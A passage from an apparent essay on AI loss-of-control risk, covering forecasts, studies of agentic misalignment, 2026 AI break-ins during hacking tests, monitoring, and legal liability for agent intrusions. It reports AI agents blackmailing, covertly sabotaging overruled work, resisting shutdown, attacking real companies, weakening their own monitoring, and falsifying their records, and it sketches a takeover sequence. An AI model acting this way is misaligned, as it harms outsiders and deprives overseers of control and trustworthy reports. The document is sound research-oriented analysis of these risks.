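Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for several tests with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was much further off, at 20 points too low. That error matters more for control than a mistake about mathematics, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face by hacking.

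Todd's results give some reason to raise estimates of the risk, because LEAP's experts think rapid progress is more dangerous than slow progress. Suppose, as a simplification, that those are the only two possibilities and *q* is the chance of rapid progress. Using the panel's medians, the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is

*q* × 10% + (1 − *q*) × 2%

Raising *q* from 20% to 80% increases the risk from 3.6% to 8.4%, but no value of *q* can take it above 10%. A higher figure would require arguing that the panel underestimated how dangerous rapid progress would be, and FrontierMath scores provide no evidence about that.

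Forecasters' record on AI progress doesn't show how well they can predict loss of control, which also depends on what goals training produces, how well monitoring works, and whether companies and governments respond in time. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP and employment so far. They had underestimated what AI could do, so their being right about the economy gives some support to the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between capability and power.

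The lack of a catastrophe so far can't show which group is better at forecasting this risk, because both should have expected none by now. If the annual risk stays constant, a 20% chance of catastrophe between 2023 and 2100 leaves about a 99% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without one. On the sceptics' estimate, that chance is over 99.9%.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But nobody yet knows how much of that skill carries over to conditional questions or other unusual ones. People are often too confident even about events a few years away. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question, about how AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow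 that at most half could be right.

AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' figures are rough but argues that governments have to guess about the future whether they speed up a technology or regulate it. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believe, and it refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. But a median of 5% gives little reason to think that the true risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

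Forecasters could build a more relevant record by predicting smaller harms and how governments respond to them. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Questions like this will have answers within a few years, so they can be used to test whether forecasters understand how governments react to dangerous AI.

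## What tests and incidents show about the risk

Much of the dispute depends on whether AI systems tend to act against the people overseeing them, and whether people could still correct a system that did. Researchers can at least partly test both questions. Until 2026, most of the evidence on the first came from invented scenarios, and critics had good reasons to distrust it. That year's incidents supplied real cases, but each side thinks they support its own view.

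### Misbehaviour in simulated companies

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent handled all of a company's email. The researchers gave the agent a reason to misbehave by having the company either turn away from the goal it had set or plan to replace the agent. A follow-up, *When does Claude sabotage code?*, reports that models often responded with blackmail or corporate espionage, despite explicit instructions against it. The technology blog ice-ice-bear (2026) puts the blackmail rate at 96% for Claude Opus 4 and at 0% for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

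A newer study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem has changed rather than disappeared. It tested 12 models, 20 times each, in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The model being tested played an agent that had objected to the plan and been overruled by the project leader. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs. In one, it reported that training had succeeded and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did.

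Open disobedience was much more common. In 88 of the 240 runs across all 12 models, agents blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team. These cases are less worrying than the covert ones because an overseer can correct an agent that admits what it did, but the agents still overrode people's decision.

With only 20 runs per model, the measured rates are imprecise. Even if a model never misbehaves in those runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate reaches 16%. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted those scenarios against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

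### Shutdown and ambiguous instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked models to solve maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers instructed o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the instructions were ambiguous because the model had to finish the problems and also let the computer shut down, without being told which mattered more. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later tested more models and agreed that the wording mattered a great deal, but found that several sometimes resisted even when explicitly told not to interfere.

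Ambiguity about which instruction took priority explains most of the original result, without assuming that the AI wanted to survive. This explanation is less reassuring about safety, because people rarely rank their instructions in advance. For example, a manager who asks an agent to finish a report tonight and to respect the IT department's restrictions will not usually say which takes priority.

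### The comparison with ape language

The most thorough criticism of this research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

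Summerfield and colleagues say that research on AI "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend, also relies on striking anecdotes. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test meant to block bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

Critics also object that some studies lack control conditions. In one study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and the models did so, which may show only that models follow instructions. The shutdown tests have a related problem, because they gave models conflicting instructions. Nobody would call the same behaviour an existential risk if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the agent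 to reach its goal, so it gives little idea how often an agent would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretend" and "willing", which imply that a model has a stable character with beliefs and desires. Like Shanahan and colleagues, they compare a model to an actor playing a part. They want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously, and they do not argue that it is impossible or unlikely in future systems.

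A member of Anthropic's alignment science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This supports part of the criticism, because a scenario chosen for its effect on an audience is a poor basis for estimating how common a behaviour is.

Other parts of the criticism have partial answers. The 2025 study included a control in which the agent faced neither a conflict of goals nor replacement, and the models behaved properly. *When does Claude sabotage code?* moved the experiment to a much more ordinary task, writing short programming functions, and the misbehaviour persisted in the most extreme case. Lynch and colleagues count every run and publish the transcripts. The central weakness remains that researchers design the situations to tempt the model.

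### Can training remove the behaviour?

The pessimists' second step, that training does not reliably determine a system's goals, becomes less worrying if developers can train such behaviour away. In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to do this by teaching models to reason about written rules against covert action. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a varied set of tests. Some of that improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested, which the researchers found itself reduces covert actions.

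*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, by measuring how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
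| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last kind of training is the most encouraging. It used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the method above it, and its examples differed greatly from the test because the person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. A model that improves on a test it hasn't practised for is more likely to have learned something general. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's written principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

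Training a model on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve its results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A score of zero on the original blackmail test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

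Kutasov and colleagues also partly agree with Summerfield and colleagues about the cause of the blackmail. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. On this account, the blackmail came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of chats, rather than from a drive for self-preservation created by training. Developers can fill such a gap once they know about it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced misbehaviour by having models read about their intended principles before the usual safety training.

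It is still uncertain how far such results extend. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents looked for remedies to ten alignment failures. The paper calls the results early positive signals, but the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

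### What Anthropic found in its own break-ins

The real incidents avoid one of the problems with simulations, because nobody designed them to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has studied its cases unusually closely. It first disclosed three break-ins during hacking tests. These involved six runs, because one model attacked the same target in four of them, out of a total of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

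In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real companies because they mistook the companies for part of a simulation. It has since withdrawn much of that explanation. The most serious case was the malicious upload by Claude Mythos 5, which also used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers reran it from various points in the transcript with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

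Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Its other diagnosis is recklessness, which it applies to Claude Opus 4.7. That model realised its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. This result fits the argument about ambiguous instructions quite well, but the Mythos 5 case fits it badly because stronger evidence of real victims made so little difference.

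In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after writing, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The comparison suggests progress, but it can't reliably show how often the models would act this way in real situations.

These cases show that a model can harm outsiders while pursuing a task, but they don't show that it has broader goals. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. It also admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

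### Could a system stay beyond correction?

A loss of control can last only if the misbehaving system keeps running when people want to stop it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but the Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

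Both assessments predate the July intrusion. OpenAI's agents did not copy their own weights to outside computers, but for more than a week they stayed active on systems where they should not have been. This suggests that a system may not need to resist correction if its overseers do not notice it. It is poor evidence that the agents were able to resist correction, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to remove them for most of that time.

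People's ability to notice sabotage is therefore central. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an AI auditor caught all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and a system trying to avoid correction would have a strong reason to hide.

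In Anthropic's review of its break-ins, the company's new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught such behaviour. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's mistaken claim to be in a simulation.

The records can also be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the test's automated scorer rather than at people. But a human investigator would have had to rely on the same records.

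Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *p* that a hidden system is running inside a company, and that a search would find it with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If there is a 10% chance that a hidden AI system exists before a search, finding nothing lowers that chance to 1.1% if the search would catch nine hidden systems in ten, but only to 5.3% if it would catch half. Nobody has a good figure for how likely a search is to catch a capable system that is trying to hide, so a clean search should reassure people less than it may seem to.

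The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, ran two exercises in 2025 in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an AI company. According to its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. The paper proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of the means of control).

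The best-informed assessments still rate the risk from 2026 systems as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### How fast the evidence goes out of date

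A low risk in July is weak evidence of a low risk the following year if models improve quickly. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

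Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores pointed to a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes add up, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 18% without AI's help.

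Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the cuts, so readers know that they are taking much of the evidence on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the finding implies a much larger effect on researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from bigger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

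Better methods in turn depend on labour and on computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so that

speed of research = √(labour × computing power)

With computing power fixed, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The similarity between these figures gives only limited support to either, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's result depends on how much experiments matter.

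Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The doubled rate of progress counts against the strongest doubts about self-improvement, because progress sped up even though ideas presumably became harder to find. But the doubling could be a one-time increase or the start of continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that results from public models alone could suggest a one-time increase, but thinks the results from Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Those results cover too short a period to show how long the acceleration will last.

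Faster progress leaves less time between a warning and the next generation of models, which weakens the sceptics' argument that institutions can adapt as problems appear, though it doesn't make any particular system harder to switch off. The danger may also become harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

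### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, became considerably more worried because of the findings. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, but the investigators found that about 1,200 had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

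That percentage has no clear scale, but it refers to a specific sequence of events. A group of agents would first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They would weaken the systems meant to find it and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more work, the group would gradually gain control of it. By then, governments might depend on the same models. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by that date.

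Sceptics such as Klonick see mainly bad engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic practices could have prevented the attack. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the attack more of a systems problem than an alignment problem and would prefer reports as dry as those on plane crashes. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems tend to produce.

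The investigation supports both readings. Wijk and colleagues found that agents understood the attack was out of scope and unethical, and that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the main message board at its height quickly joined in. The agents' instructions clearly limited them to one way of solving the task, so ambiguity is a weaker excuse here than in the shutdown tests. But many agents had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. They may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. They also did not try to disguise their reasoning.

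The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the records, and they warn that Sol may have described the agents too charitably or exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Their agreed scope did not include why training produced the behaviour, which is the question the two camps disagree about.

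Cotra's forecast is the clearest test of the pessimistic reading. Her timetable is wrong if the best agents of early 2027 cannot keep a hidden operation running when independent evaluators give them a realistic opportunity. The wider reading would be weaker if agents rarely deceived people even when deception would help them, or if removing impossible tasks from training made the behaviour disappear in other settings too.

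The sceptical reading would be weaker if agents broke out of an environment that outside engineers had checked and were watching closely. Evidence that agents were hiding from people, or keeping their access after a task had ended, would weaken it more, because poor containment does not explain why an agent would do either. In the closest case so far, which OpenAI described in October, agents weakened their own monitoring and one falsely denied it. But those agents had taken routine instructions as permission, so the earlier argument about ambiguous instructions applies here too.

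Answering some of these questions requires access that only the developers can give. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts, the ability to rerun the models, and experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

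## How existing law would treat the harm

A court could decide who should pay for an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face without knowing why the agents did it, which researchers may need years to agree on. It would look mainly at what people did beforehand and what the victim lost. The US government and a panel of English lawyers think existing law can deal with such cases. They are largely right when an AI system physically injures someone, but a company that loses money because somebody else's agent broke into its computers is in a much weaker legal position.

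### The argument that existing law is enough

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October President Trump's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, has also urged the government to enforce the laws it already has (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted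 Products'*, 2026).

An AI system is not a legal person, so any liability has to fall on people or companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that talking about agents as if they were human helps companies avoid responsibility. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he argued, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan adds in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. Kim (2023) makes a similar argument to Ferguson's about tort law in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*. She thinks the word "autonomous" hides how much control people keep, and that the real difficulty is tracing the harm back through everyone who contributed to it.

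The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reached much the same view of English law in a 2026 legal statement. The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Pinsent Masons expects it to influence them. According to the firm's *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce rejects the idea that AI has created a legal vacuum. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. On this view, a developer is more exposed to liability when its system needs less supervision.

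Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, defended the common law at a 30 September hearing that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee lists as *Rogue AI*. He said its "genius" is that judges can apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). His view has some historical support. Early in the twentieth century, an injured driver in New York could rarely sue a carmaker unless they had bought the car directly from it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), the state's highest court let a driver sue after a wheel collapsed, and other states followed without waiting for a statute.

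Ohm still predicted "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer clearer legislation, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues that AI agents call for targeted refinements to tort law, not an overhaul, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

Bessent's statement also goes beyond existing law. Making creators liable for whatever they built would be strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. In most cases, then, a victim would have to prove that somebody was at fault.

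### A $50 million break-in

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased agent's hacking skills. The rules of the test forbid internet access, but the agent gains access anyway. It enters the servers of a hotel-booking company that has never dealt with the developer, looking for material that would help with its task, and overwrites some of the company's files. The booking company spends $8 million investigating the break-in and rebuilding its systems. It also loses $42 million in profit while its website is down. Nobody at the developer told the agent to do any of this, and the break-in causes no physical injury.

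The facts resemble those of the Hugging Face intrusion, but the loss is hypothetical. The booking company wants to recover its $50 million, and its lawyers have four obvious claims to consider.

### Negligence

The booking company's best claim is negligence. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the rule for large general-purpose models. He expects tort law to govern most frontier development until legislators regulate it more heavily. But he describes tort law as society's most general way of governing serious risks of physical injury, and the booking company has suffered no such injury.

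The company must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. In most American states, people owe this duty to anyone, including strangers, whose body or property their conduct puts at risk. English courts are more reluctant to hold one party responsible for damage that another does, but they have made exceptions. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven young offenders on an island took a yacht and damaged another one nearby after the three officers supervising them had gone to bed. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty, because the officers had control of the boys and could expect them to do this kind of damage if they escaped. A developer has at least as much control over an agent in its own test, so this part of the claim would probably succeed for damage to property.

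The harm must also have been foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable developer would have expected this general kind of harm, even if it could not have predicted which company the agent would enter. Early in 2026, a developer might plausibly have argued that nobody expected a test to end in a real break-in. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, says that only the first company to have such an incident can plead ignorance. He was discussing whether a company acts knowingly under criminal law, but his point is stronger in a negligence case, where it is enough that the developer should have known.

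Breach would be harder to prove. Suppose a reasonable developer would have put the chance of a break-in this costly at 1% before the test. The expected loss would then be $500,000. A $100,000 monitor that would have prevented 80% of such break-ins would have reduced that loss by $400,000, so leaving it off would be negligent under Judge Hand's test. The developer could not escape liability by showing that its competitors also went without one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

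The developer holds the evidence for all of this. American courts can order it to produce its logs and internal messages, though the logs may be unreliable, as some of OpenAI's were in the Hugging Face case. An alert that staff had dismissed would be very damaging to its defense. The booking company generally couldn't use the developer's later improvements to prove negligence, because American rules of evidence exclude them so that defendants aren't afraid to fix a problem.

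If the evidence shows that the developer took every reasonable precaution, the claim fails and the booking company bears the whole loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate rule for agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The answer depends on how often break-ins would still happen despite reasonable care, which nobody has good data on yet.

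### When the only loss is money

Even with clear proof of carelessness, the booking company might recover little, because negligence law protects people and property much better than it protects income. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches, because the power cut had only delayed work that the factory had not yet begun.

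California has a similar limit. A 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, although the losses were easy to foresee. Judges worry that one accident could otherwise produce an almost endless number of claims. They make exceptions where the parties have a special relationship, but the developer and the booking company have no such relationship.

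The booking company's claim therefore depends on whether the agent damaged its property. If a court treats the overwritten files as damaged property, the company can claim the $8 million repair cost and the profits it lost because its servers were down. If the agent had only copied some passwords and the company had closed its website as a precaution, a court might treat the entire $50 million as purely financial loss. The company would then not have a good claim, even if the carelessness and the total loss were the same.

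American courts have disagreed about whether damage to data counts as property damage, mostly in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance contracts, so neither decision settles how a court would rule in a negligence case. The case of the hotels that lost guests while the booking site was down is clearer. They would probably recover nothing, because the agent damaged none of their property.

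### Product liability

Suing the developer as the maker of a defective product would spare the booking company some of the trouble of proving carelessness, but the company would first have to persuade a court that an AI model is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* does not count services as products, even when they are provided commercially, although its notes record that many commentators want courts to treat software as a product.

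*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on the question. A federal court in Florida allowed a claim to proceed over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court treated the app as a product where the claim concerned defects in the app rather than its ideas or expressions. The booking company's case would fit that distinction quite well, because the company is complaining about a break-in, not about anything the agent wrote. But *Garcia* was an early ruling by one trial court, and other courts do not have to follow it.

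The claim would probably fail for a different reason. American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and the developer was still testing this agent and had not sold anything. Many of the 2026 incidents also happened during testing. Even if the agent had been on sale, the booking company would again have to show damage to its property, not just lost income.

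The claim would be stronger if the developer had released the agent and it had broken out of a customer's network. The booking company could sue without having bought the agent, just as a pedestrian can sue a carmaker over faulty brakes. It could argue that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, such as one that blocked connections to unfamiliar servers.

### Treating the agent like an employee

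The booking company would like the developer to be liable for its agent as an employer is for its staff. If a human tester had broken into the servers to finish an assigned task, the developer might well be liable, even though it had forbidden this. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, against his employer's written instructions. The employer still had to pay because the driver had been doing his job, though in a forbidden way.

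The rule does not extend to software, however. An employer is liable for a wrong its employee commits, but an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong because it has no legal duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law on people who act for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This claim therefore fails for the reason Ferguson gave when he called agents tools.

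Under the ordinary rule, the developer is still liable to the booking company if one of its engineers carelessly left a connection open or dismissed an alert. But the company then has to prove that a person was careless, which it had hoped to avoid.

A Canadian tribunal has rejected the argument that a company is not responsible for what its software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the customer a few hundred dollars. The ruling is a good answer to a company that blames its software, but Air Canada owed its customer a duty to give accurate information, and the developer has no such relationship with the booking company.

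### Computer-crime law

A successful claim under hacking law would be worth the most. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is a criminal law, but it lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to a break-in and the revenue lost when a service goes down. The booking company could therefore claim most or all of its $50 million loss without proving the kind of property damage that negligence law requires.

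The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is difficult to apply to hacks by AI systems because it covers people who access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not use the CFAA to charge such hacks as the statute stands. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent and knowledge.

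Ohm said at the Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the Hugging Face attack, the report would read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but also why a prosecution is difficult, because the statute requires intent, which a human employee would have had. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", according to Stanciuc.

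Kajunju answers that developers now know what their agents can do, so they would be acting at least knowingly if it happened again. That doesn't seem to follow. A developer that knows a small share of its test runs end in a break-in is much like a delivery company that knows some of its vans will crash. The developer may have been negligent, or even reckless, but it did not intend to enter the booking company's servers.

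Wilful blindness is a better argument. American courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A developer might meet this test if it had strong signs of a break-in and switched off its logging to avoid learning more, but missing an alert would not be enough. On the facts of the example, the CFAA claim fails. The booking company could not save the claim by arguing that the agent was poorly designed, because the act rules out civil claims for negligent software design.

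### What California's AB 316 changes

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the extract in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The developer in the example could not avoid liability in a Californian court by arguing that the agent broke in by itself.

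Under AB 316, the booking company must still prove a duty, a breach, causation and a loss that the law compensates, and the limit on purely financial losses still applies. The developer can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence in itself, but it can still argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It can argue, for example, that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, which in practice is often much the same as the autonomy defence. After the disclosures of 2026, the foreseeability argument is less likely to convince a jury.

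AB 316 also does not establish intent where a statute requires it. If the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the booking company had not authorised the access, AB 316 would not make that statement evidence of what the developer knew. The plaintiff would need evidence of what people at the developer knew, or a court willing to attribute the agent's apparent understanding to the developer, which would be a large step.

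### The first lawsuits

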